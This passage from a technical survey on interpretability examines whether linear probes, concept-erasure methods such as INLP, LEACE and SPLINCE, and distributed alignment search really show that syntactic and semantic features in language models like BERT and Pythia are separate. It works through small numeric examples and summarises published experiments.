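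More dimensions make it much easier to fit many nearly orthogonal directions. A standard bound on random directions guarantees that 1,024 dimensions can hold at least 28,000 directions with every pair between 78° and 102° apart. Allowing angles from about 73° to 107° raises the guaranteed number to roughly ten billion. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) uses constructions of this kind to prove that the number of linearly stored features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Because near-orthogonality limits interference between features, we can expect training to favor it, but making all features exactly orthogonal would leave most of the capacity unused.

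Orthogonality could still hold between groups of features. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) proves for toy models that, when features fill the available capacity, they divide into groups that occupy orthogonal subspaces, so a feature overlaps only with others in its group. Syntax and word meaning might be two such groups in BERT, though the theory does not require the groups to match linguistic categories. *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* argues that superposition alone does not explain where feature directions lie, because any nearly orthogonal set of directions would be consistent with it.

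### Features that are not single directions

Some features need more than one dimension. Yao and colleagues cite Engels, Michaud and colleagues, who found that language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year as circles, and that the computations using these features need more than a single direction.

A circle of seven days also shows how orthogonality can divide one feature into two. Suppose day k lies at the point (cos(360°k/7), sin(360°k/7)). The horizontal and vertical axes are orthogonal, and the two coordinates have zero correlation over the week, so by the usual criteria they look like two separate features. But the horizontal coordinate alone cannot distinguish day 1 from day 6, and changing either coordinate without the other generally moves the point off the circle. Structural probes do not assume one direction per feature, because they measure distances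 within a subspace that can have any number of dimensions.

A feature can also be non-linear. Suppose a hidden state is equally likely to be any of the four points (±1, ±1), and the feature is present when the signs differ. The average state is (0, 0) both with and without the feature, so the difference of means is zero and has no direction. No linear probe can classify all four points correctly, but a probe that multiplies the two coordinates can. Real concepts may also lack a linear form. Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts and found no apparent direction in the output vectors for one of them, the relation between a thing and its part.

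### Consequences for the three senses of separation

The choice of inner product affects only geometric separation. If someone recodes the hidden states, probes and later layers can be adjusted to match, so what a probe can decode and what the model does stay the same. The distinction between writing and reading directions affects geometric separation because each pair of features has two angles. It also affects tests of causal separation, because an intervention along one feature's reading direction can accidentally change a second feature.

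Correlated labels distort estimates of geometric separation and directly limit informational separation. At a correlation of 0.5, each feature correctly predicts the other 75% of the time, even if their subspaces are exactly orthogonal. Causal separation is still possible if the intervention follows the true writing direction.

Under superposition, not every pair of features can be geometrically separate, though many pairs can be if the features fall into orthogonal groups. Superposition weakens separation in the other two senses without ruling it out, because it causes small leaks and side effects that a threshold in a later layer may remove. When features are multi-dimensional, the angle between two single directions is an incomplete measure of geometric separation. Non-linear features mainly affect the informational sense, since another kind of probe may succeed where a linear one fails.

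## Controlled tests of whether probes find the right separation

Nobody knows the true feature directions of a trained language model, unlike those of an invented example, so researchers test probes by controlling the data a network trains on, the sentences a probe has to parse, or the whole language. They can then check whether the probe finds what they put in, and whether it also finds things the network never needed.

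### Properties the training task never needed

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on a task for which a chosen property was useless, then probed for that property. The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it, or does neither. Of the 393,000 sentence pairs in MultiNLI, a standard dataset, they kept about 70,000 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense can't help to classify these pairs because it never varies. For comparison, they trained the same networks on an equally large sample with mixed tenses. They repeated this for the number (singular or plural) of the subject and of the object. The words that carried the property differed between the probe's training and test data, so the probe could not score highly by memorising words.

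These are the probe accuracies for a recurrent network that averages its hidden states over the sentence. Chance is 50%.

| Property | Property varied in training (%) | Property held constant (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 |

In the other three networks, holding the property constant lowered the probe's accuracy by at most 2.6 points. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When the averaging network started from random vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. Accuracy with random vectors was again about the same whether or not tense varied in training.

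When a property never varies, training doesn't push a network to use it or to discard it. Ravichander and colleagues therefore also built an artificial task from strings of the letters a, b and c, in which one string "implies" another if both start with the same letter. They inserted a c at a random position in half the strings as noise, and a probe could still detect it well above chance. Networks with fewer hidden units encoded the c less reliably but did the main task equally well, so networks may keep unneeded information simply because they have room for it.

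Two features can therefore occupy orthogonal subspaces even though the network uses only one of them, or neither.

### When a probe uses the wrong feature

A probe will use a correlated feature if that improves its accuracy. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a probe can do so even when the right feature alone classifies every example correctly. Their proof covers linear classifiers that maximise the margin, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example.

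Four hidden states are enough to show the effect. Suppose the first coordinate encodes number and the second encodes tense.

| Hidden state | Number | Tense |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1) | Plural | Past |
| (3, −1) | Plural | Present |
| (−1, −1) | Singular | Present |
| (−3, 1) | Singular | Past |

A probe for number could use the first coordinate alone and classify all four states correctly, with a margin of 1. The direction (1, 1) also classifies them correctly, and its margin of 1.41 is the largest possible. The trained probe therefore gives tense as much weight as number, and its direction is 45° away from the true one. Number and tense are uncorrelated in these data, so balancing the labels did not prevent the error. The error arises because, in the two states closest to the boundary, plural occurs with past and singular with present.

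Linear regression gives the same tilted direction here, while the difference of means gives the correct one, (1, 0). With correlated labels and no noise, regression gave the correct direction and the difference of means gave a tilted one. Neither estimator is reliable in general, but a large disagreement between them is a useful warning.

The error also affects any method that uses the probe to remove a feature. Removing the direction (1, 1) is meant to erase number and preserve tense. It turns both (1, 1) and (−1, −1) into (0, 0), which destroys tense for those two states. The other two states become (2, −2) and (−2, 2), from which number can still be read.

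Kumar and colleagues tested iterative nullspace projection, which repeatedly trains a probe and projects out the direction it finds, on classifiers that did not use the unwanted feature. They trained each classifier only on examples that shared one value of the feature, so successful removal should not affect its performance. One classifier detected contradictions in MultiNLI, and the feature to remove was the presence of negation words such as "never". They varied how often the contradiction and negation labels agreed, and whenever the labels agreed more often than chance, removal eventually reduced the classifier to random guessing. On two Twitter datasets, where the features to remove were the author's gender and race, accuracy dropped below 60%.

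Stopping the removal early did not solve the problem. In an artificial dataset, the task was to spot number words and the unwanted feature was sentence length. The task and length labels agreed on 80% of examples. When removal stopped as accuracy started to drop, the classifier's predicted probabilities still shifted by about 25 percentage points when the length changed, more than before the removal. A drop in task performance after removing a feature therefore does not prove that the network was using it.

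The proof does not cover structural probes, which fit distances instead of separating classes, but they can also use any direction that fits the training sentences. Still, such contamination is unlikely to explain why dependency distance and hypernymy distance share no dimensions in BERT, because using a correlated feature usually increases the overlap between probes.

### Parsing sentences without meaning

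In normal text, meaning gives clues to syntax. A reader who sees "dogs", "chase" and "cats" in any order can guess which words belong together. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, trained probes on normal sentences and tested them on sentences with most of these clues removed. They replaced words in an annotated English test set with invented ones, as in Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky". The invented words had regular English endings and matched the originals in part of speech and inflection, so each sentence kept its syntax tree.

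They tested the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa with the ordinary structural probe and the perceptron probe. The perceptron probe learns the same kind of distance but is trained directly to predict the tree's edges. With this probe, the share of correct edges fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points, although BERT stayed 20.4 points ahead of the best baseline without context.

In Hall Maudslay and Cotterell's test, the structural probe lost most of its advantage over a baseline that ignores the words and outputs the most typical tree for each sentence's length. BERT's lead in distance correlation fell from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's fell from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 obtained by linking each word to its neighbour.

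Hall Maudslay and Cotterell don't conclude that the models lack syntax. Training a probe on normal text does nothing to stop it from using cues from meaning. They would have preferred to train on nonsense sentences as well, but they had too few invented words. The models also had not learned the invented words, so their hidden states may have been worse for reasons unrelated to syntax.

The result is compatible with the zero overlap between syntax and hypernymy in BERT, even if syntax probes use word meaning. WordNet's hypernymy tree records that a dog is a kind of canine, but not that dogs chase cats. A syntax probe could rely heavily on which words tend to go together without using any direction that encodes the tree. The zero overlap separates syntax from one aspect of word meaning, and the nonsense sentences suggest that the separation does not extend to all of it.

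Diego-Simón and colleagues found that word predictability hardly affected their probes, so they expect probes to work better on nonsensical sentences than on long or deeply nested ones. But unpredictable real words are a milder test than invented ones, because the model has already learned what real words mean and which words they usually appear with.

### Misled by the nearest noun

Their controlled sentences also include cases where the noun nearest the verb is not its subject, such as "The dog near the cat sleeps", where the subject is "dog". On these sentences, the polar probe, a structural probe that also predicts the direction and type of each link, produced more wrong parses than right ones. It typically linked the verb to both nouns. It did better when the nouns differed in number, as in "The dog near the cats sleeps", where the verb form rules out the wrong noun, and worse when the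 verb was ungrammatical.

Nested clauses separate the effect of subject-verb distance from that of nesting depth. When each clause follows the previous one ("The dog thinks that the cat knows that the bird sings"), every subject stays close to its verb, and accuracy mostly falls with depth. When the clauses sit inside each other ("The dog that the cat that the bird sees chases sleeps"), the deepest subject is next to its verb and the outermost subject is far from its verb. In these sentences accuracy rises with depth, so distance matters more than depth.

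Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that part of the cause is the training text, in which most links are between adjacent words. A probe trained on more distant links might do better. They also say that the models may represent syntax non-linearly or get it wrong. Vigneaux and colleagues add that accuracy on a grammatical relation depends on how varied the words filling it are, which is another way vocabulary can affect a measure of syntax.

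### Probe scores and grammatical behaviour

*The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review of 147 probing studies, reports that probes detect syntax at similar rates across grammatical phenomena. But Agarwal and colleagues found that a probe's success at detecting syntax does not predict how well the model handles grammar. They measured how well models handle grammar with BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

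For each of their 32 models, they trained an ordinary structural probe, an orthogonal structural probe and a probe that predicts each word's head. This extends the orthogonal structural probe to models such as Llama 3.1 8B. But they trained the orthogonal probe only on dependency distance, so they could not measure overlap between tasks.

Across the models, the orthogonal probe's parsing score explained about 4% of the variation in BLiMP accuracy, which is not statistically significant. It explained about 1% for subject-verb agreement, but 36% for agreement between a pronoun such as "herself" and the noun it refers to. Agarwal and colleagues are wary of this exception because the score of a control probe that should have nothing to do with grammar also predicted how well models handled irregular word forms. They had trained that probe to predict how similar two words of the same part of speech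 are in a standard set of word vectors.

They also compared the probe's success on single links with the model's success on choices that seem to require them. Choosing between "sleep" and "sleeps", for example, seems to require the link between subject and verb. On three of four difficult test sets, the probe's success and the model's success disagreed in 40% to 60% of cases for most models, around the 50% expected from a coin toss.

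These results mean that a better parsing score is no evidence that the probe has found the syntax the model uses. The models may still use the subspace the probe finds. The differences in BLiMP accuracy between models were small, which makes any correlation hard to detect, and a model may need only a small part of the tree to choose the right verb.

### Word, class and combination

All these probes apply one rule to every word. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, asked whether a network also encodes grammatical class in a way that differs from word to word. For a word i in class c, such as "walk" as a noun, they average the hidden states over all its occurrences and split the average into four parts:

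M(i, c) = μ + α(i) + β(c) + γ(i, c).

Here μ is the overall average. The item part α(i) is what "walk" has in common across its uses, and the class part β(c) is what all nouns have in common. The interaction γ(i, c) is the remainder, specific to "walk" as a noun. This example has two words and μ = 0.

| Word and class | Average state | Item | Class | Interaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| walk, noun | (2, 2, 1) | (2, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 1) |
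| walk, verb | (2, −2, −1) | (2, 0, 0) | (0, −1, 0) | (0, −1, −1) |
| run, noun | (−2, 0, −1) | (−2, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, −1, −1) |
| run, verb | (−2, 0, 1) | (−2, 0, 0) | (0, −1, 0) | (0, 1, 1) |

The item part makes up 57% of the total squared length, the class part 14% and the interaction 29%. The item and class parts are orthogonal, but half of the interaction's squared length lies in the plane they span.

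Real averages also contain noise from the particular contexts a word appears in. Houghton and colleagues therefore split the occurrences in half, estimate each part once from each half, and use the dot product of the two estimates as the part's squared length. Noise that is independent between the halves then cancels on average. In simulated data with an interaction of 10%, the method gave a median of 10.07%. When there was no interaction, it falsely detected one in about 5% of cases.

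They first applied the method to artificial languages with 60 words and four classes. Each word occurs 24 times in each class, each time in a different context. The probability of the next token depends on a weighted sum of an item effect, a class effect, an interaction and a context effect. They varied the weights, the number of dimensions of the interaction, and the network that learned the language. The networks had one hidden layer of 8 to 256 units and were either purely linear or used the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. With five random seeds per combination, this gave 37,800 runs.

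The ReLU networks often developed an interaction even when the language had none. At the widest layer its median share was only 0.56%, but the method detected it in 45% of runs. To see why an interaction appears, suppose a hidden unit adds an item value of 1 or −1 to a class value of 1 or −1. The sums are 2, 0, 0 and −2, which ReLU turns into 2, 0, 0 and 0. Those four numbers can't be written as an item value plus a class value, so there must be an interaction. A linear network can't create one in this way. In the ReLU networks, wider layers also made the item and class parts more orthogonal, until they overlapped less than random directions would.

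### Six language models

Houghton and colleagues then applied the method to three sizes of Pythia and three of OPT-BabyLM, which was trained on about as much text as a child might encounter. The hidden states had 768, 1,024 or 2,048 dimensions. The test words were 78 forms used as both noun and verb and 49 nouns used as both subject and object, each occurring at least ten times in each role. The table gives the range across the six models at the last layer, except for the final row, which covers only the largest model of each family.

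| Measurement | Noun or verb | Subject or object |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the item part | 66–85% | 83–90% |
| Share of the class part | 5–10% | 4–8% |
| Share of the interaction | 10–24% | 5–9% |
| Item part that lies along the class direction | 0.35–0.67% | 0.33–0.62% |
| The same as a multiple of chance | 4.2–11.3 | 3.9–13.0 |
| Interaction that lies in the span of item and class | 11–24% | 7–18% |
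| The same as a multiple of chance | 3.5–9.7 | 3.5–11.2 |
| Accuracy of reading class within a word, without the shared class direction | 90–94% | 80–84% |

(In their main text, Houghton and colleagues give the two ranges for the class part the other way round. The table follows their appendix.)

For the last row, they removed the shared class direction from every hidden state, then trained probes to distinguish, for example, noun uses of "walk" from verb uses. With shuffled labels, accuracy was between 50% and 52%.

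This is consistent with the tiny overlap between item and class, because that overlap is measured only between what all nouns share and what all uses of a word share. It doesn't cover the interaction, which is by definition what both averages leave out. As expected from the small overlap, removing the class direction leaves more than 99% of the item part intact.

The example with "walk" and "run" shows how class can survive the removal of the class direction, which sets the second coordinate to zero. The third coordinate is 1 for "walk" as a noun and −1 for "walk" as a verb, so a probe trained on "walk" alone is always right. The signs are reversed for "run", so a single linear probe for both words could do no better than chance on that coordinate, even though a separate probe for each word could read its class perfectly. An orthogonal structural probe also uses one set of directions for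 all words, so finding zero overlap would not reveal this kind of encoding.

A probe can also be highly accurate when the interaction is small, as long as there is little noise along the relevant direction. The interaction accounts for only 2% to 8% of the total variation in hidden states, while context accounts for most of the variation.

The multiples of chance are harder to interpret. An overlap of 0.33% to 0.67% corresponds to angles of about 85° to 87°, which is close to orthogonal. Houghton and colleagues report that the components become less orthogonal, relative to chance, as models get wider. But for nouns and verbs in Pythia, the overlap itself hardly changes between the smallest and largest models (0.58% and 0.55%), while the chance level falls from 0.13% to 0.05%.

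The two multiples are also similar within most models. In the largest Pythia model, they are 11.3 and 9.7 for nouns and verbs, and 13.0 and 11.2 for subjects and objects. The random-subspace baseline assumes that hidden states vary equally in all dimensions. If they varied mainly in one to three hundred dimensions, whatever their width, we would see this pattern. Houghton and colleagues rescaled every dimension to the same variance, but the dimensions can still be correlated. The excess over chance is therefore weak evidence of a specific link between item and class. The accuracy within words doesn't depend on this baseline and is much better evidence that the separation is incomplete.

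Context could explain some of that accuracy, since "walk" tends to follow "a" as a noun and "to" as a verb. Houghton and colleagues estimated that the hidden state of the preceding word predicts 8% to 21% of the interaction at the last layer, and a non-linear prediction did hardly any better. This control covers the averages, but the probes were applied to single occurrences, which contain much more context. Houghton and colleagues also don't report how accurate the probes were before the removal, so we can't tell how much of the class information was in the shared direction.

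### From small networks to large models

Ravichander and colleagues' experiments refute the general claim that probing accuracy proves a network uses a property, even though they tested small recurrent and bag-of-words networks rather than transformers. Probes could read the random c in the letter strings although the networks did not use it. The experiments can't establish how much of the information that probes find in a large model is unused. Smaller networks kept less of the unused information, which suggests that large models keep more, but that is an extrapolation.

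The proof by Kumar and colleagues applies to models of any size if its conditions hold. The important condition is about the examples closest to the decision boundary, and it depends on the dataset as much as on the model.

Trends found in controlled tests are less reliable than counterexamples, as the study by Houghton and colleagues illustrates. In the artificial languages, item and class overlapped less than chance once a ReLU network was wide enough. In all six language models, the measured overlap was above chance, even though these models are far wider than the small networks. One important difference is that the small networks receive the class as a separate input, while a language model has to infer it from context.

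The interaction also appeared in the language models, but it was much larger, at 5% to 24% compared with 0.56% in networks that learned a language without interactions. The difference could come from English, where "walk" has some meanings only as a noun, or from the many more non-linear steps in a transformer. Training a transformer on a language without interactions would help distinguish these explanations.

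Within each family, model size made little difference. For nouns and verbs, the interaction was 23% to 24% in all three Pythia models and 10% to 12% in all three OPT-BabyLM models. The Pythia models were trained on about a hundred times as much text, so the amount of training data may matter more than the number of parameters, although the kind of text also differed between the families. The largest of the six models has 1.4 billion parameters.

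## Erasing or swapping a subspace and watching the model

Even if two features are exactly orthogonal at one layer, they may not be causally separate, because later layers are non-linear and can combine them.

Later layers can mix features that a hidden state stores in separate coordinates. Suppose the state is (a, b), where each feature is 0 or 1, and a unit in the next layer computes ReLU(a + b − 1). The unit outputs 1 if both features are present and 0 otherwise, so changing a affects the output only when b is 1. Normalisation can mix features too. Dividing the state (3, 4) by its length gives (0.6, 0.8). Setting the second coordinate to zero before dividing gives (1, 0), so erasing the second feature makes the first stronger by two thirds.

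Researchers erase a feature from the hidden state, or swap its value for the one it takes on another input, and then run the rest of the network. If the behaviour changes, the model depends on something they altered. To show that two features are separate, they must also show that altering one doesn't change behaviour that depends on the other.

### Linear erasure

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which repeatedly trains a linear classifier and removes the directions it uses. Each round projects every hidden state orthogonally onto the nullspace of the classifier's weight matrix A (the vectors x for which Ax = 0), so that the classifier gives the same output for every projected state. The process stops when no new classifier does better than always guessing the most common label.

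Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on word vectors with a male or female association. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small non-linear network still predicted it correctly 85.0% of the time. Because INLP needed so many rounds, they concluded that gender spans dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions.

That number seems to depend more on the procedure than on the feature. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), removing only the direction between the average male and average female vectors hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, while disturbing the rest of the space less. *LEACE* (2023) proves that a linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess if and only if the hidden states have the same mean for every label. Removing one direction can therefore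 be enough for two labels, since there is only one difference between their means, and k labels require removing at most k − 1 directions.

The method in that paper, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), removes these differences while changing the hidden states as little as possible. If μ is the mean state, the new state is

h − W⁺PW(h − μ).

W whitens the states, P projects them onto the whitened directions that covary with the labels, and W⁺ reverses the whitening.

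The four hidden states on which a max-margin probe for number picked up tense show the difference between the two methods.

| Hidden state | Number and tense | After one round of INLP | After two rounds | After LEACE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1) | Plural, past | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (−1, 1) |
| (3, −1) | Plural, present | (2, −2) | (0, 0) | (1, −1) |
| (−1, −1) | Singular, present | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, −1) |
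| (−3, 1) | Singular, past | (−2, 2) | (0, 0) | (−1, 1) |

After one round of INLP, a classifier can still get number right in three of the four cases, so INLP runs a second round, which removes everything, including tense. LEACE removes all trace of number and leaves tense intact by subtracting h₁ + h₂ from the first coordinate. It measures number along the regression direction, (1, 1), and removes it along the difference of means, (1, 0), which the theory section calls the reading and writing directions. Because these directions differ, LEACE is an oblique projection. It moves the states by a mean squared distance of 4, while an orthogonal projection that sets the first coordinate to zero moves them by 5.

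The guarantee covers only linear classifiers. In the earlier example of a feature that is present when two signs differ, the two classes already have equal means, so LEACE would change nothing.

### Does the model use what a probe can read?

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to test whether BERT-base relies on the features that probes detect. They erased a feature from the last layer's hidden states and counted how often the model still predicted the right word. The intact model is right 94% of the time when the input words are visible. Because any change to a hidden state can hurt performance, they also removed the same number of random directions as a control.

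| Erased feature | Probe accuracy (%) | Most common label (%) | Directions removed, of 768 | Words right after erasure (%) | Words right after random removal (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dependency relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
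| Start of phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe can read phrase boundaries from the last layer fairly well, but erasing them did not hurt the model's performance. Erasing coarse part of speech lowered the model's score by 32 points, while removing random directions lowered it by only about 4. So how well a probe can read a feature need not match how much the model uses it. Elazar and colleagues also report a rank correlation of only 0.085 between probe accuracy and importance, but this is weak evidence because they tested only six features and removed very different numbers of directions for each.

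The result for phrase boundaries applies to the last layer. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted and erased phrase boundaries from earlier layers, accuracy did fall, with the largest drop around layers 5 to 7. BERT may have finished using the boundaries before the last layer.

They count dependency relations among the features that matter for word prediction, but this claim is harder to accept. Erasing dependency relations left only 30 of 768 dimensions, and removing random dimensions did almost as much damage. With the word hidden, accuracy fell to 4.67% under both kinds of removal. By their own rule, an effect no larger than the control's is not evidence that the model uses the feature.

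A second control checks whether the erasure removed anything besides the target. Elazar and colleagues gave the model the correct labels as extra inputs and retrained the part that makes the prediction. Accuracy recovered fully for coarse part of speech but reached only 73.8% for dependency relations, so erasing dependency relations had removed other information too.

The damage from erasing part of speech also depended on the type of word. The model's accuracy at predicting hidden determiners fell from 82.3% to 16.6%, while its accuracy on hidden nouns fell only from 42.9% to 34.3%. Knowing that a word is a determiner narrows the choice to a handful of words, but knowing that it is a noun still leaves thousands. In some sentences, the model replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final".

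Erasing a feature from one layer doesn't keep it out of later layers. When INLP erased part of speech from one of the first seven layers and the words were visible, part-of-speech probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. The network presumably rebuilt the feature from non-linear traces that INLP had left. A small effect on behaviour can therefore mean that the model recovered the feature rather than that it didn't use it.

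More precise erasure changes some of these conclusions. In *LEACE*, 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions from BERT and still left part of speech readable above the baseline, while LEACE removed 17. INLP had its largest effect at layer 6, and LEACE at layer 11. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), random removal did more harm than INLP in two of three cases. It never did more harm than LEACE or mean projection, which removes the differences between means.

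*LEACE* also describes how to erase a feature from every layer, by fitting an eraser to the first layer, applying it, running the changed states through to the next layer, and fitting again. Erasing part of speech this way raised LLaMA 7B's loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while random erasure had no effect. An older linear eraser raised it to 3.24, so relying on that method alone would have greatly overestimated the importance of part of speech. LEACE may overestimate it too. In Pythia 6.9B, it raised the loss from 0.64 to 3.57, which is worse than the 2.66 obtained by predicting from word frequencies alone. Some of that increase must come from disrupting layers that never received such states in training.

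### Removing one feature and keeping a related one

Amnesic probing tests one feature at a time, but a test of separation needs two. Gender provides a natural pair, because "she" is female as a matter of fact, whereas "nurse" is female only by association. In *Don't Forget About Pronouns*, Limisiewicz and Mareček (2022) used orthogonal probes to find the components of hidden states that encode each kind of gender information, so that they could filter out the bias and keep the facts. They report that the filter reduced bias for gender-neutral professions without significantly harming language modelling. However, if a dimension encodes both kinds, the bias in it can't be removed without also losing factual gender information.

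The bias may also have been weak, which would make removing it without side effects less impressive. *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* (2025) repeated the bias measurement on the same 104 nouns and obtained similar scores, but classed the effect as small after controlling for variation between sentences. *Dual Debiasing*, a follow-up by Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil, pursues the same goal by adapting the model itself and reports that the model retains factual gender information.

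Joint subspace estimation, which Holstege and colleagues proposed in 2023, makes the separation part of the erasure. It learns two mutually orthogonal subspaces together, one for the unwanted feature and one for the main task, and removes only the first. This works well if the network writes the two features at right angles. Suppose instead that it writes them 60° apart, as in the earlier example of reading and writing directions,

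h = a(1, 0) + b(½, √3/2),

where a belongs to the task and b is unwanted. Projecting out the writing direction of b also removes a quarter of the squared length of a's signal. Reserving (1, 0) for the task and removing (0, 1) keeps a whole, but leaves b at half strength along the same direction. An oblique projection avoids both losses. It measures b along (0, 2/√3) and subtracts that amount along b's writing direction, which leaves a(1, 0).

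The 2025 successor, SPLINCE, uses an oblique projection. According to *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026), the edited states must have no covariance with the unwanted feature and the same covariance with the task label as before. If the unwanted feature and the task label are uncorrelated, the result in this example is the lossless projection just described.

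Correlated labels are harder to separate. Suppose the hidden state is (a, b), where a and b are each 1 or −1 and agree in 75% of cases. To erase b, LEACE changes the state to (a − b/2, 0), while SPLINCE changes it to (a − b/2) × (4/3, 2/3).

| Task label a | Unwanted feature b | Share of cases | a − b/2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 37.5% | 0.5 |
| 1 | −1 | 12.5% | 1.5 |
| −1 | 1 | 12.5% | −1.5 |
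| −1 | −1 | 37.5% | −0.5 |

LEACE and SPLINCE keep the same single number, so a newly trained probe could recover the task equally well from either. SPLINCE helps only if the later layers stay unchanged, because it keeps the task signal where those layers already use it. It also makes a larger edit, with a mean squared change of 1.67 compared with 1.25 for LEACE.

Neither method fully hides b here. The average of a − b/2 is zero for both values of b, so logistic regression on all the cases learns nothing about b. But among cases with a = 1, b can be read off exactly, because a − b/2 is 0.5 when b = 1 and 1.5 when b = −1. Even over all cases, guessing b from the sign of a − b/2 is right 75% of the time, because the sign gives the task label. The theorem behind LEACE doesn't rule this out, since it covers convex losses such as cross-entropy, and accuracy isn't one. *Erasing the Wrong Thing*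 (2026) distinguishes guarding a feature over a whole dataset from guarding it within each task label.

The same problem may explain a result in *LEACE*. Erasing gender from BERT's representations of short biographies reduced a profession classifier's accuracy only from 79.3% to 77.3%, while the gap between its success rates for men and women in the same profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When the classifier was free to adapt to the erased representations, its accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158. Ravfogel and colleagues had anticipated this problem and ran each round of INLP on a single profession.

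### Swapping coordinates between inputs

Erasure can leave a network with hidden states unlike any that real text produces. An interchange intervention instead gives a feature the value it has on another input. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues developed, learns which subspace to swap.

DAS starts with pairs of sentences that differ in the feature, a base and a source. If the k columns of Q are orthonormal directions, the swap turns the base's hidden state into

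h_base + QQᵀ(h_source − h_base).

For example, let Q be the direction (0.6, 0.8), the base state be (1, 2) and the source state be (3, −1). The base has the value 2.2 along Q and the source has 1.0, so the swap moves the base by −1.2 along Q, to (0.28, 1.04). Its value along the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6) stays at 0.4. The rest of the network then runs on the new state, and gradient descent rotates Q until the output matches the one expected if the base had the source's value for the feature.

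A probe learns from labels, while DAS learns from the model's behaviour, so it can't settle on a direction that later layers ignore completely. Orthogonality guarantees only that the other coordinates stay the same. If the network writes a second feature at 60° to the swapped direction, some of that feature will move too. A high success rate is therefore evidence that the subspace matters, but doesn't show that it affects nothing else. (RAVEL, a benchmark, and multi-task DAS add that second requirement.)

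### Syntactic islands

*Causal Drawbridges* (Boguraev and Mahowald, 2026) applied DAS to a well-known puzzle of English grammar. In "I know what she smiled at", the word "what" belongs in the gap after "at". Some constructions, called islands, block such a link. "I know what she hates art and loves" sounds wrong but "I know what she looked down and saw" sounds fine, even though both have a gap in the second of two joined verb phrases. People's ratings of 33 such phrases form a continuum. Language models match it fairly well, with correlations between 0.54 and 0.80 across 25 models.

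Boguraev and Mahowald trained one-dimensional swaps on simple pairs such as "I saw what she got" and "I saw that she got". They then applied these swaps to the joined phrases in GPT-2, Pythia 410M and Qwen2 0.5B. The swaps were more effective in phrases where the model accepted a gap more readily. This suggests that the models use their ordinary mechanism for gaps in the acceptable cases, and that something blocks that mechanism in the others.

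To find the blocking, they trained new swaps in which an unacceptable phrase received the value from an acceptable one. As a control, they trained the same kind of swap with reversed labels, to measure how much a learned direction can achieve regardless of the model's mechanism. The real swaps were more effective and worked on phrases outside the training set. Across all the phrases, position along the learned direction tracked how strongly the model predicted a gap.

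Boguraev and Mahowald then projected 100,000 short pieces of text onto one of these directions, taken from GPT-2's hidden states at the word "and". Phrases such as "look up and see" fell at one end, and lists such as "meat and bread" fell at the other. They propose that the model represents two kinds of "and", one that links connected events and one that only joins items.

They caution that they can't rule out surface correlates, such as whether the first verb takes an object. The concern is reasonable, because a simple classifier given only averaged word vectors for the first verb phrase separated the 16 phrases used in training and validation without error. The swaps also had an effect from the first verb onwards, before a reader could know whether the sentence would contain an island. The direction is clearly relevant to the model's behaviour, but it may represent a type of vocabulary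 as much as a rule of syntax. The experiments also don't test whether the swaps leave other grammatical behaviour alone, so they provide little evidence about separation.

### Can a swap work through the wrong pathway?

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) raised a more basic objection, that a swap can change the output through a pathway the model does not normally use. Suppose the hidden states at some layer are (1, 0) for one kind of input and (−1, 0) for the other. Later layers ignore the first coordinate and would respond to the second, but the second is zero on every real input. The model does the task by some other route. Swapping either coordinate alone has no effect.

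DAS, however, could choose the direction (1, 1)/√2. Swapping along it moves (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The inputs differ only in the first coordinate, which doesn't affect the output, but the swap changes the output by activating the second coordinate, which is the same for every input. DAS can easily find such a direction because it searches for directions with a large effect on the output.

Wu and colleagues (2024) replied that the technical definition of this illusion also covers explanations most people would find acceptable. They also argued that the cases Makelov, Lange and Nanda found in practice came from how those three trained and evaluated their interventions.

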